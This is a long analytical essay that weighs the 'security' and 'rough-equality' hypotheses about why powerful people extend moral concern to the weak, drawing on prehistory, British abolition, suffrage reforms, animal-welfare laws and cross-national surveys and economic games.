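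If Buchanan and Powell are right, the agent's safety makes kindness more likely by removing one obstacle to concern, but doesn't guarantee it. Several of their other conditions depend on other people having some power. An absolute ruler doesn't have to trade with outsiders, answer to public opinion or listen to critics, and may surround himself with people who benefit from telling him that he is in danger. He could therefore be safe from real threats and still feel threatened. As with any version of the security hypothesis, safety helps only if the agent is already capable of concern.

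A single example of a kind or cruel ruler would refute none of these accounts, because all of them allow for both. They differ over how rulers' behaviour should change with circumstances. If rulers generally became harsher as their subjects lost the means to resist, even while the rulers felt perfectly safe, that would favour the coalition account. Buchanan and Powell's account would gain support if harshness followed the rulers' fears and had little to do with their subjects' strength.

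### How far claims about prehistory can be tested

Nobody can observe what early humans felt about strangers, so researchers have to infer it from bones, tools, living foragers and other apes. Each source has problems. For example, chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of humans, but chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours while bonobo groups get on relatively well. Buchanan and Powell conclude that the ancestor humans share with both apes was more like a chimpanzee, because signs of domestication in bonobos suggest that their peacefulness evolved later. They acknowledge that new evidence could overturn this inference.

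Living hunter-gatherers are an imperfect guide too. Most of the groups anthropologists have studied had already dealt with farmers, traders or states, and many had been pushed onto poor land. The fact that many such societies restrain bullies makes it more likely that their ancestors did too, but it can't show how often those ancestors killed bullies, or that the killings changed human genes.

Skeletons sometimes provide more direct evidence of care. Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from what is now Iraqi Kurdistan, lived for years with a withered arm and an injury that had probably blinded one eye. If others fed him for his own sake, concern for the weak existed in conditions as harsh as any that Buchanan and Powell describe. But the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler warned in 1991 against inferring so much from bones. A man with such injuries may have done useful work, and his companions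 may have been his relatives. Isolated acts of kindness are also consistent with H1, which concerns only how widespread and stable inclusivist morality is.

Gavrilets used a formal model to show that an urge to defend victims could evolve if coalitions were effective enough, but a simulation can't establish that early human coalitions were that effective. Buchanan and Powell call their own account a "how possibly" explanation, though one that has to fit a wide range of evidence.

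They also argue that their main conclusion doesn't depend on getting prehistory right. Perhaps the earliest humans lived in tiny family groups and helped everyone they met, and only later learned to exclude outsiders. Or perhaps they lived in rival bands from the beginning and later learned to make exceptions for trading partners and allies. Either way, their descendants could include or exclude others depending on the circumstances. So the claim that humans are flexible is fairly secure, but discoveries about the distant past can do little to confirm it. We can learn more about what makes people include or exclude the weak by studying people whose circumstances we can measure.

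## What the history of slavery, the vote and animals shows

Over the past 250 years, powerful people have several times given up advantages over weaker ones. Britain abolished a slave trade that it dominated, European elites gave poor men the vote, and many countries passed laws against cruelty to animals. These groups differed in how well they could fight back. Poor men in Europe could threaten a revolution that might succeed, enslaved people could revolt but usually lost, and animals could do nothing. If the strong restrain themselves only because of what the weak can do, poor men should have gained the most and animals nothing. If restraint comes from safety and wealth, all three groups should have gained as countries became richer and safer.

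### Whether slavery had stopped paying

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. If slavery was still making Britain richer, these laws count against the rough-equality hypothesis, because the enslaved had no vote in British elections and no army that could reach Britain. If slavery had become a burden, Britain gave up little by ending it, and the laws are weak evidence about moral concern. The security hypothesis would be less plausible if the campaign against slavery had made the most progress when Britons were most afraid, or if rich and safe countries had generally kept their slaves.

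The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that humanitarians won because slavery had become an economic burden and its economic defenders had become weak. On his account, the Caribbean colonies helped to finance British industry in the eighteenth century but mattered less to the industrial economy that followed. Manufacturers who wanted free trade had no reason to support planters who sold expensive sugar in a protected market.

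Drescher (1977) argued in *Econocide* that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. The trade figures support this. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Much of the decline that Williams described therefore came after abolition, and abolition helped to cause it.

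After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but thought he should have distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and their structural defects. A business can stay profitable for years while depending on a protected market and worn-out soil. Williams's explanation works better for 1833, when the planters had less political influence, than for 1807.

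### What Britain paid

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call the British campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
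|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The navy, diplomacy and legal costs | 0.05% |

The items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the figure for the slave trade.

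Most of the cost was lost business. Compensation, the navy, diplomacy and legal costs together took only 0.14% of national income. Kaufmann and Pape compare their total of 1.78% with the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, but governments pay out aid, while most of Britain's loss was money it stopped making from slavery. Giving up that income was a real sacrifice, but it wasn't generosity, because Britain owed it to the enslaved to stop profiting from slavery.

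The largest payment, £20 million under the 1833 act, went to the slave owners. Parliament paid the freed people nothing and required most of them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. So even if concern for the enslaved helped bring about emancipation, the terms reflected who had influence in Parliament.

Many Britons knew that they would pay for abolition. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year more for sugar because import duties protected the free-grown crop. Parliament then equalised the duties on free-grown and slave-grown sugar, but in 1850 it rejected a motion to withdraw the costly anti-slavery squadron from Africa.

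Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At its peak it took up more than 14% of the fleet. Slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850, and the trade fell sharply only after Brazil banned it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape attribute that ban to British coercion. Britain had begun searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845. When France objected to searches of its ships, Britain suspended the agreement that allowed them. Britain was helping people who had no power, but it bullied weaker states to do so and deferred to a strong one.

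### Why Britons opposed slavery

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery wrong, but no significant campaign against it began until the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who believed that God would punish England for slavery and other sins. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only 3.5% of adults in 1807 and about 6% in the mid-1830s. They succeeded because the main parties were closely matched and needed allies.

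On this account, many abolitionists were trying to save England's soul, which isn't quite moral concern for the enslaved. But people who expect God to punish them for enslaving Africans must already think that enslaving Africans is a serious wrong. The belief also supplied what most arguments from a possible stronger agent lack, a superior who knows how the strong have treated the weak and judges them by it. (The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses British abolition to argue that social movements can correct a society's moral errors.)

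The timing gives the security hypothesis some support. Between 1791 and 1805, when revolution and war made many reforms look dangerous, Parliament rejected every motion to abolish the slave trade. It acted in 1806 and 1807, soon after the victory at Trafalgar had made a French invasion much less likely. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that inclusivist morality is a luxury good, although Britain was still at war with Napoleon and short of allies.

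The Netherlands fits the hypothesis less well. The Dutch had long been among the richest people in Europe, yet they had no mass movement against slavery and didn't abolish it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Wealth may have helped Britons act on their objections to slavery, but it didn't make the Dutch as determined to end it.

The evidence for the selection hypothesis is also mixed. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, as slave-owning competitors took its markets. If Britain had depended on sugar as much as Barbados did, abolition might have ruined it. But it had a large industrial economy and the strongest navy in the world, so it could lose in one market and remain dominant.

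### What the enslaved did for themselves

In August 1791 enslaved people revolted in French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which was then the richest sugar colony in the world. Two years later, with Spanish and British forces attacking, the colony's French commissioners proclaimed emancipation, partly to win over the rebels. The government in Paris extended it to all French colonies in 1794. British troops tried for five years to take Saint-Domingue and left in 1798 after losing more than 10,000 men, mostly to yellow fever.

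Napoleon later sent armies to bring the colonies back under control. In Guadeloupe, French troops crushed the resistance in 1802 and restored slavery, which lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves defeated a French army weakened by disease and declared Haiti independent in 1804. France had freed the slaves in both colonies and then tried to subdue both, which makes the comparison close to a natural experiment. Freedom lasted only where people could defend it, so this is among the strongest historical cases for the rough-equality hypothesis.

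Haitians had enough power to prevent another conquest, but not enough to refuse to pay for their freedom. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs, largely to compensate former slave owners, in return for recognising Haiti's independence.

Slave revolts in the British colonies failed militarily. The largest began in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and involved tens of thousands of people. Soldiers and militia defeated the rebels within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. Yet Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. Williams thought Britain by then had to either free the slaves or watch them free themselves.

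Fear of another Haiti may have moved some members of Parliament, but the revolt also aroused sympathy in Britain. White colonists in Jamaica blamed Baptist and Methodist missionaries and destroyed their chapels. Some of the missionaries returned to Britain and described what they had seen to the Dissenting congregations that already formed the core of the movement. The rebels made slavery more expensive to maintain and gave people in Britain more reason to care. We can't tell how much each effect contributed, because both came from the same events and both made Parliament more likely to end slavery.

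### Why scarce workers can become less free

Slaves were enslaved because they were extremely useful, but on the rough-equality hypothesis, being useful should protect the weak. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) explained why valuable workers might lose their freedom.

Suppose a family can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on free land. Nobody can hire the family for less than 10 sacks, so a landowner who does no work makes nothing. If the state forbids peasants to leave, the landowner can give the family the 4 sacks it needs to survive and keep 6. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can.

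He based the idea on Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. In between, the state fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates. Its conquests opened up better land to the east and southeast, and so many peasants moved there that the soldiers couldn't find enough labour for their estates. The government then restricted the peasants' right to move.

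Free workers may produce more than slaves without making slavery unprofitable. If a free worker produces 12 sacks of grain and earns 10, while a slave produces 8 and eats 4, the owner makes 2 sacks from the free worker and 4 from the slave. He therefore keeps the slave, even though the country loses output. Domar thought slavery more certain to end in a crowded, stagnant country where wages have fallen to subsistence. Owning workers brings no advantage there, so they "become free provided they stay poor", whether or not anyone cares about them.

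Domar admitted that his hypothesis couldn't explain what happened in England after the Black Death arrived in 1348. The plague made labour scarce, but serfdom declined. In much of Eastern Europe, serfdom grew stronger as population fell. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that allows for both outcomes.

In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes it harder for a worker to refuse, such as guards, confiscated documents or friendly courts. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work hard. But it also improves workers' alternatives, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Whether employers use more coercion depends on how the gap between the value of a worker's output and the worker's best alternative changes. Suppose the output is worth 10 and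 the alternative 4, a gap of 6. If a plague raises them to 14 and 5, the gap grows to 9 and employers use more coercion. If it raises them to 14 and 9, the gap shrinks to 5 and they use less.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Western European peasants gained good alternatives to working for their landowners, especially in towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and its landowners could sell grain to the West at high prices. The peasants' value to their employers therefore helped them only if they could work elsewhere.

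In the model, a coerced worker is also worse off with a more productive employer, who gains more from using force. Economic growth can therefore make coercion worse. Domar points out that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from seed, greatly increased the profits of American slavery. He adds that American planters probably used better techniques and more capital than slave owners in Latin America or serf owners in Russia, and defended slavery with much greater zeal. Wealth may reduce the fear that makes people cruel, but the security hypothesis leaves out that new ways of getting rich can also give people more reason to be cruel.

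### Votes as a way to prevent revolution

The British poor lived much closer to Parliament than the enslaved did and were a greater danger to it. If the rough-equality hypothesis is right, elites should have shared power when people without the vote were dangerous and kept it when those people were quiet. If elites instead extended the vote because safety allowed them to feel concern for these people, they should have done so in calm times.

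*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why an elite that fears revolution would give the poor votes instead of money. In their model, the poor can overthrow the elite only in occasional periods of unrest. The elite can offer to tax itself for the benefit of the poor during such a period, but the poor know it will stop once the danger has passed. Extending the vote solves this problem because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

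Suppose that the elite can transfer at most 10 units a year to the poor, that a revolution would be worth 60 units to the poor, and that the poor have a discount factor of 0.9. With the vote, the poor would get 10 units every year, which is worth 100 today. Without it, they get 10 now and 10 in each later year of unrest. If the chance of unrest in any later year is *q*, these transfers are worth 10 + 90*q* today.

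| Chance of unrest each year | Value of payments without the vote | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | Extends the vote, since the payments are worth less than a revolution |
| 60% | 64 | Pays and keeps power, since the payments are worth more |

The poor may therefore be less likely to get the vote if they are a constant threat, because the elite's promise to keep paying them is then believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the proposition behind this result. One complication is that the poor might accept payments for now if they expected to get the vote at the next outbreak of unrest. In the first row of the example, payments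 now and the vote later would be worth about 57 units to them, still slightly less than a revolution.

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major reform bill in 1831, fits the theory well. He opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". But politicians may exaggerate a danger to win over reluctant colleagues, so economists have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on what politicians said.

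In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened elites felt. One more revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform, which would turn a 10% chance into about 16%. Something else might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured factors would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as those they controlled for to explain the whole result.

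In the winter of 1830–31, farm workers in southern England burned hayricks and broke threshing machines in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies near riots were considerably more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Most voters in that election were men of some property, so people with something to lose seem to have supported reform when they saw violence nearby.

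The same researchers, Aidt and Franck, got a different result when they studied members of Parliament. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* compares how members voted on the reform bill's second reading in March 1831 with the unrest, petitions and public meetings in the places they represented. Rural violence had no clear effect. Urban violence had some, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more, and members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. The bill passed by 302 votes to 301, so any of these influences could have decided it.

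Petitions are hard to classify because a member of Parliament who read one might have feared what the petitioners would do next, wanted their support, or decided they were right. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, also doubt that the reform was mainly a concession. They argue that the Whigs wanted to limit the Crown's power so that Parliament could safely pay for stronger police forces, which it did soon afterwards. If so, the threat from below was real, but the elite responded partly by preparing to suppress it.

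*Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) finds that the poorer classes across the world fought their way into representative institutions. Some elites later took the vote back, though Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that they can't. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and took the vote from 2.8 million men two years later. Black men in the American South lost the vote in practice after federal troops stopped protecting them in 1877. In both cases, as in Guadeloupe, people lost a right when they no longer had the power that had secured it.

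### Women's suffrage

Women threatened no revolution of their own, so their enfranchisement is a better test of whether men gave up power without being forced to. *Conquered or Granted?* attributes it mostly to electoral considerations. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) finds that in 44% of the countries that granted women the vote, they got it gradually, after some men had it. In another 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform. In 15%, women gained the vote along with all other citizens. The rest followed a mixed path, often when democracy returned after a dictatorship.

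Teele argues that in the gradual cases, politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced serious competition and expected women to vote for their party. A party that was sure of winning had little reason to add millions of new voters. This supports the usefulness part of the rough-equality hypothesis, since women could offer votes even though they couldn't overthrow the government. But those votes were valuable only because men were already competing for votes.

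In the overwhelming majority of cases, a women's movement demanded the vote before politicians granted it, as DuBois points out in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*. Such movements could embarrass governments, and some British suffragettes broke windows and set fire to buildings. This put pressure on politicians, although much less than the threat of revolution does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

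Swiss men voted directly on whether women could vote in national elections. About two-thirds rejected the change in 1959, and about two-thirds accepted it in 1971. No revolution threatened Switzerland in either year, and an ordinary voter had no party majority to protect, so many of the men who voted yes in 1971 had probably come to think it was fair. That counts against a strict version of the rough-equality hypothesis. But Switzerland had long been one of the safest and richest countries in the world, and its voters still did not agree until 1971, so safety and wealth were not enough to persuade them.

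The right to vote is also different from moral concern. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* notes that people rarely treated women as having no moral standing, and that much moral progress has meant giving more weight to those who already had some. A Swiss man in 1959 might have loved his wife and daughters and still voted against letting them vote.

### Laws for animals, and many more animals killed

Animals can't riot, petition or vote, so any costly law that protects them for their own sake counts against the rough-equality hypothesis. Such laws have been passed. But people have also treated animals worse as they became richer and safer, which counts against the security hypothesis.

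In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to cruelly beat or mistreat horses, cattle and sheep. In 1835 it extended protection to dogs and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting, and in 1876 it regulated experiments on live animals. Many other countries passed similar laws. The European Union banned barren battery cages for laying hens from 2012, and in 2018 California voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves whose eggs or meat are sold in the state.

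Some early supporters of these laws cared less about animals than about public order, and thought that cruel sports made the poor violent. The laws were also easier on the rich. Parliament banned cockfighting, a working man's sport, in 1835, but didn't ban hunting foxes with hounds in England and Wales until 2004. Even so, the battery-cage ban is hard to explain as a way of keeping the poor in order, because it mainly benefited hens and raised the cost of producing eggs.

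Meanwhile, people killed far more animals. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), world meat production grew from about 70 million tonnes in 1961 to about 360 million in 2022. The number of land animals slaughtered rose even faster, from about 8 billion a year to more than 80 billion, or from fewer than 3 per person to about 10. Around 75 billion of those killed in 2022 were chickens. One cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so the move from beef to chicken greatly increased the number killed. These figures leave out fish, which the FAO counts by weight.

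Rising incomes were a large part of the cause. In China, the meat supply grew from about 4 kilograms per person in 1961 to more than 60 as the country became richer. India's remained around 5 kilograms even though incomes there also rose several times over, so religion and custom can limit the effect of wealth. Vitamin supplements, antibiotics and selective breeding also contributed by making it possible to keep thousands of fast-growing birds indoors, which made chicken cheap.

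Wealth therefore widened both concern and exploitation, often in the same household. A family that becomes richer may pay for an operation on its dog and also eat chicken several times a week. Neither decision has much to do with fear. The security hypothesis explains how people stop hating those they think are dangerous, but fear was never the reason people kept hens in cages. Making the strong safer doesn't remove the conflict when they want something that the weak have.

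If we judge by the number of animals affected, exploitation has grown much more than protection has. Concern might still catch up when people are rich enough. In Germany, meat consumption fell from about 61 kilograms per person in 2018 to about 52 in 2022. But price rises and health worries may account for much of this, and global meat consumption is still growing.

Competition also limits what one country can do. Britain banned the narrow stalls that confine pregnant sows in 1999. Its pig herd shrank by roughly 40% over the next decade, while shops sold more pork from countries that still allowed the stalls. A strong pound and outbreaks of disease also contributed to the decline. As with sugar after 1807, a country that stopped a cruel practice lost business to countries that continued it. California tried to avoid this by applying its rules to all pork sold there, wherever the pigs were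 raised.

### Beings that have left the moral circle

Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, argues that people who describe history as a widening moral circle overlook the groups that have left it, such as gods and ancestors. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and gave the gods food, treasure and slaves. Families made offerings to their ancestors and kept estates together for the sake of the dead and the unborn. Most people in modern Western countries do none of this, and courts often refuse to enforce the wishes of someone who died long ago.

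One reply is that people changed their minds about facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that we don't become more humane when we stop executing witches because we no longer believe in them. Likewise, someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo because he doesn't exist hasn't become less caring. This reply works for gods but not for ancestors, because everyone agrees that ancestors existed and had wishes. It is less clear that ignoring those wishes can harm them now.

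The gods are also a poor example of concern for the weak. Worshippers thought that gods could send plague or victory, and made many offerings to win their help. People stopped making offerings when they no longer believed that anyone was there to reward or punish them, as the rough-equality hypothesis would predict. The same may be true of ancestors in societies where people expected the dead to intervene in their lives.

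Prisoners are a better example, because they certainly exist and have very little power. Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 men in the United States are held in solitary confinement each day, and a Justice Department estimate of 216,000 victims of sexual abuse in detention in 2008. He doubts that this is much better than the measured physical punishments of earlier centuries. The comparison is difficult because nobody collected such figures for eighteenth-century jails. But the American figures show that a rich and militarily secure country can neglect people who are wholly in its power. A defender of the security hypothesis could answer that many Americans feel threatened by crime, and this may be right, though a person in solitary confinement threatens hardly anyone.

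Gwern also argues for the security hypothesis. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, although some of its citizens have spied for other countries. He thinks this is because no traitor could now expose the country to invasion, and expects that the restraint would quickly disappear if the danger became real. He points out that the government did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for passing on secrets about nuclear weapons, the one serious threat the country faced. This is a single comparison, but it illustrates how people can mistake the effects of safety for moral improvement.

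### One history with many causes

Few historical cases are as informative as these. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear example of a state making large sacrifices over a long period for a moral cause abroad, and they chose it because it was so extreme. A theory that fits British abolition may not fit any other case. It would help to know how often powerful countries considered an act of mercy that required sacrifice but decided against it. Such decisions leave few records, and nobody has counted them.

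The cases also aren't independent. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more seats to towns where Dissenters were strong, and the first Parliament elected under it freed the slaves. William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign against slavery in Parliament, also helped to found the first society for preventing cruelty to animals, in 1824. If unrest among English farm workers helped to pass the Reform Act, it may also have helped to free people in Jamaica. Counting the cases as three separate victories, whether for moral concern or for the power of the weak, would therefore count some of the same events more than once.

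Too much else was changing in Britain between 1780 and 1850 to isolate the effect of any one cause. Besides the wealth, safety, literacy and cheap printing that Buchanan and Powell point to, the country had a religious revival, fast-growing towns and a larger middle class. Historians can't rerun the period without one of these to see what difference it made. Comparisons with other countries, such as the Netherlands, help a little, but the Netherlands differed from Britain in many ways besides its lack of a mass movement.

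Most of the surviving accounts also come from the winning side. British writers had an interest in remembering abolition as an act of conscience, and Williams accused British historians of dwelling on it while neglecting the slave trade that came before. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises the "mythologising" of the naval campaign. Enslaved people left far fewer records, and the officials who recorded rebels' words in Jamaica were often preparing to hang them. Animals left no accounts, so we know how people felt about them only from those who owned them, ate them or campaigned for them.

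## What surveys across countries and people show

Historical records rarely show why the strong spared the weak, so psychologists and economists have studied living people. Some ask people whom they care about, while others give people money and measure how much they share. If the security hypothesis is right, concern should extend furthest in the safest and richest countries, and among the safest and richest people within them.

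### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, introduced a questionnaire for measuring the size of a person's moral circle. Respondents sort 30 people, animals and natural things into the four zones of moral concern, worth from 3 points down to 0, so totals run from 0 to 90. The 30 items form ten categories of three, so each category can add up to 9 points. These averages come from 117 Americans:

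| Category | Examples | Average out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Partner or spouse | 8.90 |
| Own group | Co-worker, American citizen | 6.40 |
| Revered people | Soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | Refugee, "mentally challenged individual" | 5.35 |
| Outsiders | Foreign citizen, member of an opposing party | 4.52 |
| Highly sentient animals | Chimpanzee, cow | 3.85 |
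| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest | 3.53 |
| Less sentient animals | Chicken, fish | 2.64 |
| Plants | Apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist | 1.10 |

The average total was 44. Chickens, fish and bees each received about 0.9 points, slightly less than the 1 point that means "minimal" moral concern.

The total score is a poor measure of whether someone cares about the weak in particular. Suppose one respondent gives full marks only to family, their own group, revered people and outsiders, and another only to family, stigmatised people and both groups of animals. Both score 36, but most of the beings the first respondent cares about can trade, vote or fight, while many of those the second cares about can't. A fifth of the available points go to plants and the environment, which on most views have no interests of their own. People who cared more about outsiders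 cared only somewhat more about animals, with correlations of 0.36 for highly sentient animals and 0.26 for the rest.

Scores are somewhat related to what people do. In the last of six studies, Crimston and colleagues invited participants to join a letter-writing campaign for an organisation that seeks legal rights for animals such as chimpanzees. After controlling for empathy and several other traits, each extra point on the scale raised the odds of joining by about 6%, so ten extra points would raise them by nearly 80%. The estimate is imprecise, and writing a letter is a small sacrifice.

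### Wealth, safety and the size of the circle

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel are the best-known defenders of a link between safety and values. They argued that people who grow up taking survival for granted, a condition they call existential security, care less about order and material goods and more about freedom, tolerance and having a say. Their evidence came mainly from the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. Richer countries score much higher on what they call self-expression values.

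These values are only loosely related to moral concern. Respondents score higher for being happy, having signed a petition, trusting other people, ranking free speech above fighting inflation, and saying that homosexuality can be justified. The last answer shows tolerance of a group that has often been weak, but someone can tolerate people without giving any weight to their interests.

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries in 2018 and 2019. National income per person did not predict the size of people's moral circles, and neither did a broader index of prosperity, the homicide rate or the level of democracy. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. A typical country's average was within about 3 points of the overall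 mean of 46, while individuals typically differed from their own country's average by about 13 points.

This result counts against the security hypothesis, but the study wasn't a very strong test of it. Most participants were students with an average age of 22, and a student in Uganda or Pakistan is probably safer and richer than most people there. The sample also contained too many high-income countries. And because income and prosperity usually rise together, a model that includes both can easily miss an effect they share.

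The clearest results came from comparing people within the same country. People who agreed more strongly with the statement "I completely trust most other people" had wider moral circles than their compatriots. People who saw a large gap between rich and poor had narrower ones, and lower trust accounted for part of this difference. Trusting strangers is one way of feeling safe, so the security hypothesis may describe individuals better than countries. But Kirkland and colleagues acknowledge that caring about strangers may instead make it easier to trust them.

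### Disease or weak government

In a more specific version of the security hypothesis, infectious disease makes people keep to their own group, because outsiders may carry infections that locals can't resist, and relatives and neighbours provide care when someone falls ill. Across 65 countries, the burden of disease correlates at 0.71 with an index that combines strong family ties and religiosity. Diseases that people catch from one another account for this pattern, while those they catch only from animals, such as rabies, contribute little to it. This fits the hypothesis, since avoiding outsiders doesn't protect people from diseases carried by animals.

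*Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) tested this theory, which it attributes to Fincher and Thornhill, against the simpler idea that where courts, hospitals and public services work badly, people may rely on family and friends as their only insurance against any kind of trouble, including disease. Hruschka and Henrich used three measures of preference for one's own group, covering up to 121 countries. In the table, a value near zero means no relationship, and a negative value means the preference is weaker where government is more effective.

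| | Collectivism | In-group favouritism | Strength of family ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness, simple correlation | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.52 |
| After controlling for disease and world region | −0.52 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| After also controlling for religion | −0.31 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| Disease, simple correlation | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| After controlling for government and world region | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

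Among countries in the same part of the world, disease no longer predicts any of the three favouritism measures. Government effectiveness still predicts all of them, although its link to family ties disappears when the model includes religion. The measures also didn't predict whether government got better or worse between 1996 and 2009, which makes it less likely that favouritism caused poor government, at least over so short a period.

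To get closer to causation, Hruschka and Henrich used the death rates of early European settlers in the colonies. Where many settlers died, Europeans tended to set up systems for extracting wealth instead of settling, and government there is often less effective today. Differences in government that go back to settler deaths can't result from modern favouritism. This history could also explain why disease and favouritism go together, since disease kept settlers away and left weak institutions behind. However, the method works only if the conditions that killed settlers affect modern favouritism through government alone, and settlers mostly died of disease, which on the parasite theory affects favouritism directly.

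None of the three measures shows how people regard those who can't repay them. The collectivism scores come from the work attitudes of IBM employees, and the favouritism scores come from questions about family life, nepotism in firms and whether employers should prefer compatriots. People who rely on cousins because the courts are corrupt may still care about strangers.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into teams using a colour-identification task. Participants then made repeated real choices between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player would gain more. They favoured their own team in all 20 countries, even though the teams meant almost nothing. They favoured it less where government was more effective, as the security hypothesis predicts.

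The published odds ratios imply that a typical participant in an average country would choose the generous option about 57% of the time for a teammate and 22% for an opponent. In an otherwise average country whose government was one standard deviation more effective, the figures would be about 47% and 17%. People in well-governed countries discriminated less because they were less generous to everyone, especially their own side. A decline in favouritism is therefore weak evidence that concern for outsiders has grown.

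The results on disease were mixed. Favouritism was stronger in countries that had reported more deaths from COVID-19, which fits the parasite theory. It was also stronger in countries that had historically lost fewer years of healthy life to disease. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup count this as support for a link between health threats and favouritism, but fewer lost years mean less disease, so this result suggests the opposite.

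### Markets and offers to strangers

Trade may widen people's concern more than wealth does. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. In one experiment, the dictator game, a player divides a day's local wage with an anonymous person who must accept the split, so a player who cares only about money keeps all of it.

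Average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the sum across populations. The recipients couldn't punish, refuse or repay, so a strict rough-equality hypothesis predicts that they would get nothing. Players may have worried about what the experimenters thought of them, but Henrich's team ran extra tests and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the main differences between populations.

The team measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of calories its people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. Communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food gave about 3.4 percentage points more in the dictator game. Market involvement alone accounted for about half of the variation in average gifts among the 15 populations. Followers of Islam or Christianity also gave more, but that result was less certain because few participants followed a local religion.

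Income and wealth made no clear difference in the dictator game once the researchers took markets into account. The Orma and Samburu herders of Kenya bought about 70% of their calories but were not rich by international standards. These findings fit the idea that wealth itself makes people generous less well than they fit a narrower claim by Buchanan and Powell, who list markets among the institutions that let groups cooperate peacefully.

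Henrich proposes that societies which trade with strangers do better if people learn to treat strangers fairly, and that people come to follow such norms for their own sake. If so, the norm spread because it was mutually beneficial, but people still show restraint when they have nothing to gain. That restraint may extend only to people who resemble possible trading partners. A cash game between two adults can't show whether the norm also protects prisoners or farm animals.

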